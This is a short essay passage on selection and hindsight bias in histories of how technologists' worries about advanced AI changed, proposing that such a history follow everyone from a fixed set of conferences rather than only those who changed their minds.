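Most accounts of this change, including the best documented ones, are about people whom historians and journalists noticed because they changed their minds. Journalists are more likely to write about a computer scientist who now fears a technology they helped invent than about a colleague who has held the same opinion since 1998. Suppose that, of 1,000 technologists, 50 became more worried and 50 became less worried. If journalists wrote about 20 of the first group and two of the second, their readers would think that ten times as many technologists had become more worried as had become less worried.

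Hindsight also affects which documents people choose. Someone who searches old emails for warnings will find some, and those warnings will look wiser than they did at the time. The same person will pass over warnings about things that never happened, such as Yudkowsky's expectation in 1998 that grey goo might arrive within a few years.

A fairer history would choose its people before finding out how their views changed. It could start with everyone on the programme of the Extropians' 1997 conference, or the speakers at the 2008 AGI conference in Memphis, and follow each of them to the present. Some would have become more cautious, and some would still want superintelligence soon. Others would have lost interest in it altogether, and they are the hardest to find because people seldom write about losing interest in a subject.
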